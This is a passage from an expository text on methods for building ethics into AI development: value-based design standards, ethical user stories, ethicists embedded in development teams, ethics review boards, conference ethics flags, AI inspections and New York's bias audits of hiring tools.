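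Brey and Dainow's Ethics by Design, which grew out of two EU-funded projects, is much more prescriptive. Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, recommends it for AI projects but does not require it. A team starts with six values, which largely follow the EU expert group's guidelines, and checks whether the system's purpose violates any of them. It then turns the values into requirements and the requirements into tasks, and fits the tasks into its usual way of working. The full version has 63 tasks over six phases, from setting objectives to testing.

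For the screening firm, this method's list of requirements already includes contestability, meaning that people can dispute what a system does. The list also says that AI should never make the final decision on important personal matters, which would probably rule out automatic rejection. Under this method, the team also plans its record-keeping early, because detailed logs are very hard to add to a finished system.

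Critics find Ethics by Design cumbersome. Its developers reply that even half a per cent of the time on a large project could amount to weeks or months. For five people working for a year, half a per cent is roughly 45 hours, or less than an hour per task. Not every task applies to every system, but a proper check of the training data for bias could take all of that time.

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published its standard 7000 in 2021 after five years of work. Under this standard, a specially trained "Value Lead" guides the project, and the team and the people affected answer three questions taken from moral philosophy. For the screening firm, they would be roughly these:

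- What would be the benefits and harms if employers everywhere used the software? This comes from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences.
- What would years of using it do to people's character? Recruiters might lose the habit of judging for themselves. This comes from virtue ethics.
- Which personal principles does the team think the software affects, and which are too important to give up? This comes from duty ethics.

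The team groups the answers under "core values" and breaks each one into more specific qualities. It then writes a requirement for each quality, asks what could prevent the system from meeting it, and adds a control. In the firm's case, the core value is contestability, the quality is a timely answer, and the requirement is that a person replies within five working days. The threat is that the employer fills the job first, and the control is the lock on the vacancy. A numbered "Value Register" links all of these, so an engineer who wants to remove the lock can see why it is there. Requirements may also concern the organisation, such as hiring enough reviewers.

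| | Value-sensitive design | Ethics by Design | IEEE 7000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A technology, a value or a setting, and the people involved | Six values chosen in advance | A planned use and three ethical questions |
| Steps | Conceptual, empirical and technical work, in any order | Assess the purpose, set requirements, assign and carry out tasks | Find and rank values, set requirements, identify threats, add controls |
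| Result | A design and the reasons for it | Ethical tasks and records within the normal process | System requirements traceable to values through a register |

These differences affect whose values count. Ethics by Design relies on values that governments and international bodies already endorse, which protects applicants if the firm would rather not hear from them. But a ready-made list can narrow a team's attention. Spiekermann and Winkler describe students in Vienna who assessed an app for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. Those who had read a list of values chose privacy as the main issue. Another group, which visited the shop and did not use the list, learned that customers cared more about getting help quickly. Because the groups differed in both respects, the visit may have mattered more than the list.

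Under IEEE 7000, executives and representatives of the people affected rank the values. They must consider the law and existing ethical guidelines, and not treat people merely as a means to an end. In the shop, data protection law could therefore move privacy back up the ranking. At the screening firm, though, the executives would have a financial interest in the result, and the standard would give an applicant who disliked the ranking no way to appeal.

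Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, which may have influenced her comparison of it with value-sensitive design. She and Winkler acknowledge that it is demanding. In one of their case studies, a telemedicine company had already settled its business purpose and its managers were reluctant to change it. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system," but said he would use the method again. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, also list two problems that had no easy solution: responsibility for connected services that a company hardly controls, and measuring how ethical a system is.

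### Models without a fixed use

Designing for a particular context is harder when the product is a general-purpose language model. People might use the same model to write covering letters, score job applications and get emotional support. Its developer cannot foresee every use, so it cannot interview everyone who will be affected.

Building values into a language model is also technically difficult. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) points out that programmers can write values into ordinary software as fixed rules, while a language model learns them from data and reflects them only as probabilities. The screening firm can program the lock on vacancies to work every time. If it uses a language model to explain rejections and 98 per cent of the explanations are accurate, 160 of the 8,000 people rejected each month will receive a misleading one.

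A company that builds on a general model can still use these methods, because its product has a definite purpose. It should use ordinary code to enforce the most important guarantees where it can, and have people check what the model writes. The model's developer can plan for broad types of use, but has to leave much of the detail to the companies that build on it.

### Ethical user stories

Many software teams work in short cycles called sprints and choose their next tasks from a list called a backlog. They often write those tasks as user stories, which briefly state what someone wants and why. An ethical user story states an ethical requirement in this form. The screening firm might write, "As a rejected applicant, I want a person to reconsider my application before the job closes, so that a software error doesn't cost me an interview."

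Card decks can help teams think of user stories that address ethics. *ECCOLA* (2020) describes a deck of 21 cards in eight themes. In each cycle, the team picks and discusses the cards that seem relevant, and the product owner, who manages the backlog, turns the results into stories. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021) reports on a project that used the cards and workshop notes to write stories about how passengers move through a digitised port terminal. *Making ethics practical* (Halme, Jantunen and colleagues, 2024) also proposes user stories as a way to bring ethics into software engineering.

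The main advantage of writing ethical concerns as user stories is that engineers already read the backlog every week, whereas they may never open a separate ethics document. They can also trace a story back to the concern behind it and forward to the code. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) warns that the stories are difficult to scale up for larger projects. They also have to be ranked against everything else in the backlog. If a customer wants faster searches, the product owner can leave an applicant's story at the bottom for a year without ever rejecting it. A story about one person's wishes also suits a single feature, such as a form for challenging a decision, better than a question about the whole system, such as whether to score applicants at all.

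### A comparison with ordinary planning

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared the three ethical questions with product roadmapping, the ordinary practice of planning features around technology, competitors and customers' needs. They recruited 71 information systems students, who worked on a bicycle courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform. The students first drew up a roadmap, then took a six-hour introduction to the moral theories and planned the same product again using the questions.

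| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Additional ideas from the ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas connected to a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Groups of people considered | 2.3 | 4.9 |

The harms included exhausted couriers and children who became less creative. About 62 per cent of the value ideas in the roadmaps were technical, such as security and ease of use, compared with 5 per cent in the ethical exercise. Environmental values hardly appeared in either.

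The comparison favours the ethical questions. Everyone did the roadmap first, so they had already thought about the product. The ethical exercise also had three rounds and, unlike the roadmap exercise, told students to look for harms. The researchers counted repeated ideas only once, but this does not remove the other advantages. The zero from the roadmap exercise mainly shows that people planning a product don't mention its dangers unless asked. Many companies plan this way. To find out whether the philosophy helps, researchers would need another group whose only extra instruction was to list possible harms. The students also built nothing, so the experiment can't show whether more ideas lead to a better product.

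### The Delft evaluation

Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel, of Delft University of Technology, studied what professionals did with design for values after learning it. They taught a course on it twice at a Dutch government IT organisation between March 2022 and March 2024. The subject was sensitive because the Dutch tax authority had used algorithms to falsely accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud, and the government had resigned over the scandal in early 2021.

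Each course had six four-hour sessions over three months. The twelve participants listed in the evaluation included project managers, advisers, system architects, a designer and a director. They practised on two invented AI systems. One scheduled electric car charging using data on electricity prices, solar power and drivers' preferences. The other predicted who was eligible for public benefits and notified them. For each system, participants identified the people affected, imagined future scenarios, turned a value into requirements and worked on conflicts.

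The researchers observed the sessions, led group discussions and carried out a survey straight after the course. They met one group again after a year and the other after several months. At these meetings, participants responded to thirteen statements by raising a green card, a red card or both. There were nine answers to each statement, including these:

| Statement, in short | Agree | Both | Disagree |
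|---|---|---|---|
| I know more about the ethics of data applications | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| I can raise ethical matters with clients | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| I use parts of the course in my assignments | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| The course gave me practical tools for daily tasks | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Because of the course, I discuss values more often with my team or clients | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| I need more practice to use the methods well | 6 | 0 | 3 |
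| I need more support from my organisation | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Participants most valued having a shared vocabulary, which let them bring up awkward subjects with clients, particularly at the start of a project. But they said they did not use the method to translate values into technical requirements, the step that most distinguishes it from a general discussion of ethics. This may be partly because many of them advised clients or managed projects and did not regard ethical design decisions as part of their daily work.

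The course led participants to add the methods to contracting documents, set up a working group on AI and work on a "value compass" for the organisation. One participant had worked on a real application much like the benefits example. The team had considered privacy, transparency and fairness, but had assumed that people failed to claim benefits because they didn't know about them. The participant now saw that some people might distrust the government, in which case a notification would not solve the problem.

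One participant said that government teams facing value conflicts quickly settled for "good enough," often because they had run out of time and money. Sattlegger and colleagues concluded that the method needs support from leaders and a place in an organisation's procedures. They also criticised it for offering little help with questions of power, such as who gets to take part in a design.

The answers about support seem to contradict that conclusion, because nobody simply agreed that they needed more support. The discussions suggest this was because participants found their own organisation fairly open to ethical questions, though some wanted clearer guidance on its values, and depended heavily on the goodwill of clients. A course for the IT organisation's staff could do little about clients who had already decided what they wanted.

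The evaluation has serious limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Participants were mostly volunteers who already cared about the subject, so they may have been unusually enthusiastic, but they also had less room to improve. The same researchers designed the course, taught it and judged its effects, and their choice of lectures may have influenced which values participants noticed. The researchers had no comparison group and did not examine any system before and after the course. Participants noticed more talk about ethics in their teams afterwards, but could not tell whether this was because of the course or because the whole Dutch government was paying more attention to ethics.

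## Ethicists working inside development teams

Many people who took the Delft course learned a design method but did not regard ethical design decisions as part of their daily work. Embedded ethics makes this work the job of ethicists or social scientists, who join the development team, go to its meetings and deal with ethical problems alongside the engineers.

The idea of placing ethicists inside research teams is older than the current concern about AI. During the Human Genome Project, the US government paid for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, at first separately from the laboratory work. More recently, the government has sought to place ethicists and social scientists inside large genetics projects. A group at the Technical University of Munich adapted this approach to medical AI and began testing it in 2019.

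### The Munich proposal

Few engineers have studied ethics systematically, and a short course will not make them experts. An ethicist, however, can learn enough about machine learning to follow a design meeting. In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed that ethicists and developers work together from the planning stage until the product is in use.

The ethicist may have trained in philosophy, medical ethics, sociology or anthropology, but needs a basic knowledge of the technology and of the clinic where people will use it. Ideally the ethicist is a full member of the team. If a project can't afford that, an ethicist who works elsewhere can join its meetings regularly. McLennan and colleagues reject the cheaper option of calling an ethicist only when the team thinks it has a problem, because the team may not notice one. At the screening firm, length of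 stay probably looked like an ordinary target variable, so nobody would have thought to ask an ethicist about it.

Before work starts, the team should agree how often everyone will meet, who makes decisions and what happens when the ethicist and the developers disagree. The lead developer may make the final decision, much as a doctor remains responsible for a patient after consulting a hospital's ethics adviser, or the team can decide together. The ethicist should state which moral theory an argument relies on and why it suits the project, so that an engineer can dispute the reasoning.

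McLennan and colleagues also answer part of Mittelstadt's objection that AI developers lack medicine's shared aims and history. A team building a tool for hospitals can draw on both, and an ethicist who knows hospitals can help the team use them in the design. This is a good answer for medical AI, but it would not help the screening firm much, since employers and applicants have no comparable shared aim.

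### The toolbox

The Munich group went on to run seven projects in health AI, and *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2025) describes how the embedded researchers work. At the start they study the technology, work out whom it affects and agree with their colleagues on what their job covers. During development they attend the regular meetings, work in the same building where possible and talk to engineers individually. They report the problems they find and agree on changes with the team. At the end they check what became of each problem and make sure publications state the product's limits.

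They choose from nine methods:

| Method | What the embedded researcher does |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder analysis | Maps who has a part in the project or feels its effects, and where their interests conflict |
| Literature review | Collects problems that others have found with similar technology |
| Ethnography | Sits in on daily work and records how the team makes decisions |
| Peer-to-peer interviews | Asks colleagues about their work and the assumptions behind it |
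| Focus groups | Asks people outside the team to discuss realistic scenarios together |
| Interviews with affected groups and outside experts | Looks for experiences that the literature has missed |
| Bias analysis | Checks whom the data leave out and which factors the model ignores |
| Workshops | Presents findings to the team and works out a response with it |
| Joint publication | Writes up the results with engineers and doctors, so that technical readers see them |

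The METHAD project used bias analysis on software that advises on moral dilemmas in hospitals. Its team consisted of two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor. If the software was given only how much longer a treatment would keep a patient alive, it could recommend treatment that the patient would find unbearable. The team therefore made sure that the software also took estimates of the patient's later quality of life. This affects the input screen as well as the model, because doctors need a field in which to enter those estimates.

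Willem and colleagues advise teams to include a factor when in doubt, since removing one later does less damage than missing one that matters. That is sensible in medicine but would be risky for the screening firm, because every extra fact about an applicant's health or family gives the model another way to discriminate.

Another Munich project, MedAIcine, examined models that flag unusual chest X-rays. The researchers compared the models' performance by sex, race and age, and by combinations of these. The gap between men and women was wider among older patients, which left older women at a particular disadvantage. Willem and colleagues report this disparity but do not describe a fix to the models.

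Workshops had a modest but definite effect in DR-AI, a project on diagnosing skin disease and reading scans. The embedded researchers organised discussions around model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, the uses it is unsuitable for and how well it works for different groups. The discussions contributed to the limitations section of a joint paper, and the team attached a model card to the paper. Developers who want to reuse the model can now see those limits, but as far as the account goes, the workshops changed only the documentation and not the model itself.

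All this takes much more time than the design methods in the previous section. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time ethicist for the whole project. They acknowledge that many projects can't pay for this, especially in poorer countries, and suggest that such projects embed an ethicist only for selected phases.

### Ethics parallel research

Two ethicists at the University Medical Center Utrecht described a similar approach for biomedical technology in general, including gene editing as well as AI. In Jongsma and Bredenoord (2020), in *Ethics parallel research*, "parallel" means that the ethicist works at the same time as the scientists and in close contact with them. The approach has six parts:

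1. Untangle disputes in which people disagree even about what the problem is.
2. Begin while the technology is still developing.
3. Work from within, alongside the scientists.
4. Gather evidence from patients and other likely users.
5. Give the public a part in deciding what to develop and how.
6. Consider effects on people's identity and relationships as well as safety and cost.

Most of this resembles the embedded ethics approach used in Munich. The main difference is that an embedded ethicist serves a particular project, while Jongsma and Bredenoord also want the ethicist to help society judge a whole technology. Their approach may therefore lead to a rule for a field instead of a product feature.

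Their example is organoids, small organ-like structures grown from human cells. Biobanks store them for research and treatment. In interviews, many donors with cystic fibrosis described their organoids as both closely and distantly related to them. Asking for consent only once, at the start, suits that relationship poorly, because nobody knows how scientists will use the material in ten years. Ethicists proposed "consent for governance", in which donors learn how the biobank makes decisions and the biobank accepts continuing duties to protect their privacy, involve them and share benefits. The screening firm could apply the idea to the old CVs it keeps for retraining.

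Jongsma and Bredenoord admit that early guidance is difficult for the reason Collingridge gave, and that ethicists must learn when to join and leave a project. They add that a technology can change the values people use to judge it, so early recommendations must stay open to revision.

### The Responsible Robotics pilot

The fullest account of embedded ethics in practice comes from Responsible Robotics, which ran in Munich from 2020 to 2024. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) describes how it joined a university programme building GARMI, a humanoid robot meant to assist older people and their carers. The programme had 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers under six senior ones. Responsible Robotics brought in ethicists, lawyers and social scientists who study technology. It also paid two of the programme's own robotics researchers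 to join, and they introduced the newcomers to the rest of the laboratory.

The embedded group met weekly, with a larger meeting every three months, and its members attended the robotics programme's planning meetings. Early on, the two sides ran a stand at a trade fair and taught 20 students for four days. Breuer and colleagues say these small projects built enough trust for a joint study of GARMI's design, though they did not transform anyone's research.

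That study produced a data recorder. The ethicists had started with the philosophical question of who is responsible for what a robot does. The lawyers raised the more immediate question of who would have to account for an injury. Answering it would mean reconstructing what the robot had done, so the engineers proposed that GARMI record its own data. The team then held focus groups with healthcare workers and members of the public, and concluded that nurses and older users, as well as technical investigators, should be able to understand the record. The final design therefore shows an incident visually. It also stores as little data as possible and protects what it stores.

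The engineers might have added a recorder anyway, since aircraft have carried them for decades. The display for non-experts is better evidence of the embedded researchers' influence because it came from the focus groups. The recorder also connects ethical work during development with ethical work afterwards. It cannot prevent an accident, but it gives investigators evidence that the designers had to plan to collect.

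The embedded researchers also changed how the engineers dealt with nurses. The engineers had been showing care workers videos, assuring them that the robot was nothing to fear and letting them try a robot arm. The social scientists objected that this treated nurses as people to win over, even though nurses knew more about care than anyone in the laboratory. They organised a workshop in which three robotics researchers and three nursing experts built models from Lego and discussed the values a care robot should serve. In separate focus groups, nursing students suggested ways of setting up the robot that the team had not considered.

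Responsible Robotics started two years after the programme began, so it had no influence on the first choices about what to build. Some focus groups disappointed the engineers because members of the public kept turning from the scenarios to superintelligence and robots replacing nurses, which gave them little they could use in designing an assistance robot. The doctoral students found that joint work took time from the specialised research they needed for their degrees. The effect on the engineers was strongest among those in the embedded project, which suggests that it weakened with distance from the project.

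The people who ran the pilot also wrote the account of it, and had reason to see it as a success. But they are frank about its difficulties, and others can inspect the recorder's design. They did not measure whether GARMI became safer or more useful to older people.

### Two American research programmes

Ethicists in the United States had a much harder time in two large medical AI programmes whose federal funding required them to include ethics. For a 2026 study, researchers read the funding documents and interviewed 17 people for about an hour each, including eight with expertise in ethics, five with expertise in computing and one who managed grants at a funding agency. Each programme linked several projects at different institutions, with an ethics team in each project and a central ethics group.

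The first problem was unclear terms. One funder asked for "ethically sourced" data, but an ethicist told the interviewers that "nobody knows what it means". The phrase also focuses attention on how a project obtains its data rather than on what people later do with the data.

Without a definition, the two sides disagreed about what counted as ethical work. According to one interviewee, some data scientists said they were doing ethics when they were only removing bias from an algorithm. A bioethicist wanted to ask who had a say in collecting the data, whom the data represented and who might suffer from their use. When one ethics team tried to join discussions of privacy tools, the data collectors thought it was overstepping its role. Some values also conflicted. Sharing data openly helps other scientists, and withholding data can harm patients, but releasing them may expose the people they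 describe.

The ethicists had little power to settle such arguments. Further funding depended on meeting data targets, but there was no similar penalty if the ethical work fell behind. In one programme, the lead investigator's university held the main grant and the other institutions were subcontractors. The lead investigator had promised the funder completely open data, so other arrangements were never a real option, however many colleagues objected.

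Timing was also poor. One team planned a council of community members to advise on data collection, but the budget was unavailable for a year, and collection had begun by then. A funder also replaced ethics teams that had scored badly in review with teams from rejected proposals, so ethicists had to work with colleagues they had never met on goals they had not set. The researchers called this "widget-ization", meaning that managers treated an ethics team as a replaceable part. Some teams ended up holding office hours, where most visitors asked technical questions.

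Even the better-integrated teams had trouble making time for unexpected problems. This difficulty may be inherent in embedded ethics, because an ethicist inside a project discovers such problems, while a grant pays for the results listed in the proposal. One team noticed a privacy risk in data that were about to be released, and writing a statement about it took hours the team owed to a promised study. A project could avoid this by leaving part of the ethicist's week unassigned.

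Leadership made a difference. One interviewee stayed engaged because the head of the project made sure that colleagues listened. Elsewhere, a data scientist led the ethical work through hackathons (short events at which people build software together), and his team developed shared values without an embedded ethicist. This suggests that ethical work does not always need a specialist.

These findings come from a small group, and interviewees helped recruit others, who may have shared their views. Ethicists also have an interest in arguing that they need more power. But the grants manager confirmed that the funder had replaced teams, and thought that colleagues who only wanted to produce data had unintentionally disrespected the ethicists. The researchers did not examine the finished datasets, so they could not tell how much harm the ethicists' weak position had done.

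Responsible Robotics may have done better because it had its own money and its members had chosen to work together. But the American programmes were much larger, and most of their work was producing data. The interviewees may also have been more candid because they spoke anonymously, while the Munich researchers were writing under their own names about colleagues they still worked with.

### Closeness and independence

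An ethicist who works with the engineers hears about a decision before it is final and knows enough to suggest a practical alternative. But she may write papers with the people she ought to criticise, and depend on their project for her salary. Jongsma and Bredenoord warn of "going native", or adopting the outlook of the group one has joined. They add that outsiders may think she is there only to make the project look ethical.

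Tigard (2025), who helped write the Munich proposal, recalls in *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* telling developers, "We're not here to police you". The reassurance makes sense because engineers who expect punishment will hide their doubts, but it may also lead them to think they can safely ignore the answers they get.

The robotics pilot offers some evidence on each side. Its members criticised their hosts' approach to nurses in print and kept working with them, so close collaboration did not prevent public criticism. In the joint study, though, they accepted the programme's framing of the problem, since producing requirements for GARMI presupposes that someone should build it. Breuer and colleagues also cite social scientists in an earlier project who called their relationship with the laboratory "deceptive" because they avoided raising problems openly for fear of harming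 their research.

The American ethicists had a different problem because they were formally part of the programmes but had little role in the decisions. They risked losing their independence without gaining influence.

Between them, the Munich and Utrecht researchers suggest or describe several safeguards:

- **Disclosure.** The ethicist states who pays for the work and how close the collaboration is.
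- **A second ethicist.** Someone from outside joins when the project proposes specific guidelines.
- **Separate funding.** The ethicist's salary does not come from the project's leaders.
- **A procedure for disagreements.** The team decides in advance who has the final say and how the ethicist can object.
- **A published record.** The team reports the problems it found, its reasoning and any disagreement it could not resolve.

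Disclosure is easy, but it only warns readers about a conflict of interest. A published record would do more, because others would see when a manager overruled the ethicist. A record is also the hardest measure to get a company to accept. At the screening firm, a frank record would discuss the ratings given by a customer's managers, which the customer would want to keep private.

Jongsma and Bredenoord propose disclosure and a second ethicist but test neither, and McLennan and colleagues do not test the procedure or the record. Responsible Robotics had separate funding and its members criticised their hosts, but a single project can't show that they would have kept quiet if the hosts had paid them.

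### Missing comparisons

None of these accounts compares a project that had an ethicist with a similar one that did not. A large company could make the comparison by randomly assigning ethicists to ten of its twenty product teams. The other ten would each need an extra engineer, because otherwise any improvement might come from having a larger team. A year later, testers who did not know which teams had ethicists could compare the products' error rates and how often users successfully challenged a decision.

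Such a test would miss some of the benefit, because an ethicist's best contribution may be a feature the team decided not to build. In describing a project on ethics in research teams, UC Santa Cruz asks whether success can feasibly be measured at all, and says no consensus has emerged on the best way to integrate ethics. Breuer and colleagues note an older complaint that writing about embedded research contains little about its practical effects.

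Nearly all the evidence above also comes from medical research with public or university funding. That funding can end for political reasons, as it did in 2025 when the Trump administration ended research grants, including some for AI ethics. Companies have a steadier reason to pay for embedded ethics if it helps them sell products. Tigard argues that it does, by helping them avoid redesigns and user complaints, but he gives no figures. McLennan and colleagues expect some companies to ignore an ethicist whose advice costs them money.

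## Reviews and audits by people outside the team

A company can ignore an embedded ethicist whose advice costs it money, but it would find it harder to ignore someone who controls a grant, a place at a conference or permission to use a product. In an ethics review, people outside the team decide whether a project can be funded, published or released. In an audit, they examine a finished system, or the organisation that made it, against stated criteria.

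Outsiders often see a project late. Their influence depends largely on what they can withhold and on how much of the work can still change when they review it.

### Funding that waits for a review

American universities already require an Institutional Review Board to approve a study before researchers collect data from human participants. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Many boards therefore decline to review AI research that involves no human participants, even if the resulting system could harm many people.

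Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. A Stanford institute that funds AI research agreed to hold back each grant until the review was complete. Applicants submit a statement of at least a page with their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain how they will address those risks in the design. The organisers added the requirement for this explanation because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

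The institute first chooses proposals on merit. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each proposal, including one from a related field and one from a different discipline. The panel includes computer scientists, doctors, philosophers and anthropologists. It passes the proposals that worry it least and asks the other applicants to respond to its comments. It can recommend that the institute refuse funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

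In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six of them large. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every proposal. One large project was about AI tutors for schools. The panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term might concentrate on those least likely to drop out and so neglect poorer students. The researchers agreed to test the tutor with diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity.

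The panel got less from a team developing sensors that detect stress at work, which an employer could use to monitor staff. At first the team explained only how it would protect its research data. It eventually promised to describe the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper it published, but a company that copies the sensor could still leave them out.

Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey, and 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design. Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a smaller effect. Four could name something concrete they had changed, and one of these had made privacy the project's main question. Six expected changes later, and five saw none. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the project had already collected, even though the review took place before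 funding.

Bernstein and colleagues did not know how the researchers had approached ethics beforehand, and a few of the researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The panel's written comments are better evidence that outsiders notice problems. On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, the panel raised a problem that the applicants had not mentioned. How much those problems mattered is less clear, and one medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with that question.

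The method depends on the organization being able to withhold something the team needs. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could require a similar review before approving new staff. At the screening firm, managers could refuse to hire more engineers for the model until someone outside the team had read the plan, including its definition of a suitable applicant.

### Conferences and ethics flags

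AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so conference organisers have some power over them. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) note that the organisers gave little guidance on writing it.

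Technical reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical problems. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 flagged papers went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions. It had received more than 9,000 submissions, so nearly all authors faced no ethical requirement beyond the statement.

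Nanayakkara and her co-authors read a sample of the statements and sorted what they said. Researchers wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) gathered the statements from the whole conference and found that researchers also varied in their willingness to discuss harms as well as benefits. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Neither analysis could show whether writing a statement had changed anyone's research, because researchers wrote the statements when their projects were nearly over.

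Another conference, ICLR, publishes the papers it rejects along with their reviews, so researchers can follow what authors do next. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 48,000 ICLR submissions and found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later public versions of 446 of those papers and compared each with the original to look for changes that addressed the ethics concern.

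| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Methods, such as the data, model or tests | 5 | 1% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |

In 83 per cent of the later versions, the methods and procedures in question were unchanged. In the remaining 17 per cent, authors had made changes such as removing names from data, obtaining consent or adding safety tests.

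Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version, which would go to reviewers who did not know about the earlier ethical concern. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern. In at least one case that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others did, so its authors had little reason to think that ethics had led to its rejection.

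The 17 per cent could be too high or too low as a measure of influence. Some authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, and the study would have missed any who abandoned a project because of a flag. Some of the "no change" papers may not have needed any. In six of the 25 histories, which the researchers chose for variety, the authors were already doing what the reviewer wanted. The study has no comparable figure for technical criticism, much of which authors may ignore after a rejection. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview compared peer review to a coin flip.

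Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check how the concern was handled. They also want conferences to require a short ethics submission before the experiments are complete. That would bring the review closer to the stage at which Stanford's panel does its review, although a conference has no funding to withhold.

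### One inspection method at two stages

The same kind of outside team can examine a system before or after engineers finish it. Z-Inspection is a method for assessing AI against the EU expert group's guidelines. A team of technical, medical, legal and ethical specialists works through scenarios of how people will use a system, records the problems and conflicts between values, and matches them to the guidelines' requirements. DataEthics.eu's *How to use the EU's trustworthy AI guidelines in practice* explains that the team identifies ethical issues and makes recommendations but doesn't certify the system. The owner decides what to do next.

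In Copenhagen, a team examined software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The developer had trained and tested it on recordings of calls from 2014, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and dispatchers were already using it. The team was concerned that the software might be accurate on average but work less well for callers from minority groups. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, so dispatchers had difficulty knowing when to believe one.

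A randomised trial published in 2021 by the Danish researcher Stig Blomberg and colleagues suggests that how dispatchers responded to the software mattered as well as its accuracy. Among calls the software flagged, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1 per cent), while those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent). The difference could be due to chance. The trial did not test whether explanations would have helped, but it gave the city a reason to look at how dispatchers used the alerts.

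Another Z-Inspection team worked with the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence on a system that classifies images of skin lesions and explains its classification to a doctor. The system was still in early design, and the specialists discussed it with the engineers as they worked. Public collections of skin images mostly show light skin, so a classifier trained on them may miss cancer in darker skin. The table compares what each owner could still do about similar problems.

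| Problem | Cardiac-arrest detector, already in use | Skin-lesion classifier, still in design |
|---|---|---|
| The data may leave out some groups | Measure errors by group, retrain, and validate the new version while calls continue | Collect other images before training, or limit whom the system is for |
| Users can't tell why the system reached a result | Train dispatchers or change how alerts appear; replacing the model would mean new trials | Choose the model and its explanations together |
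| The tool may not suit its users | Adjust the dispatchers' routine around it | Decide which doctors it is for and what they need to see |
| The purpose itself may be wrong | Withdraw a service that may be saving lives | Change the purpose on paper |

The Copenhagen findings could still lead to substantial changes, but each would take longer and would affect a working emergency service. The Copenhagen team could, however, ask real dispatchers what they did when an alert appeared, while the team examining the skin classifier had to imagine how doctors would behave. A developer that can afford only one inspection faces a small-scale version of Collingridge's dilemma, because changes are easier before a system is in use but the evidence is better afterwards.

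The two inspections covered different systems, so they are not a controlled comparison. Many of the same people took part in both and wrote the accounts of them, and nobody has measured whether either inspection made its system safer.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has the best-known law requiring outside audits of AI, and it covers the kind of product the screening firm sells. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten working days before using it. No one who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in it can serve as the auditor.

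The auditor receives data on how the tool has treated applicants and calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. In the earlier example, the model selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum. An employer can publish this ratio and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help someone sue under discrimination law.

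The impact ratio is a version of demographic parity, so an audit would not show that the model in the example satisfies equal opportunity. The city has in effect chosen one definition of fairness for every employer, which at least makes results comparable. The law also leaves out age and disability, so even a perfect audit would not have covered Derek Mobley's claims against Workday on those grounds.

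Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. In 2024, they reported finding 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test. One that sorts 5,000 applications by score can say that its recruiters make the decisions, and an outsider cannot tell from a website whether they do. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because a missing audit does not show whether an employer complied.

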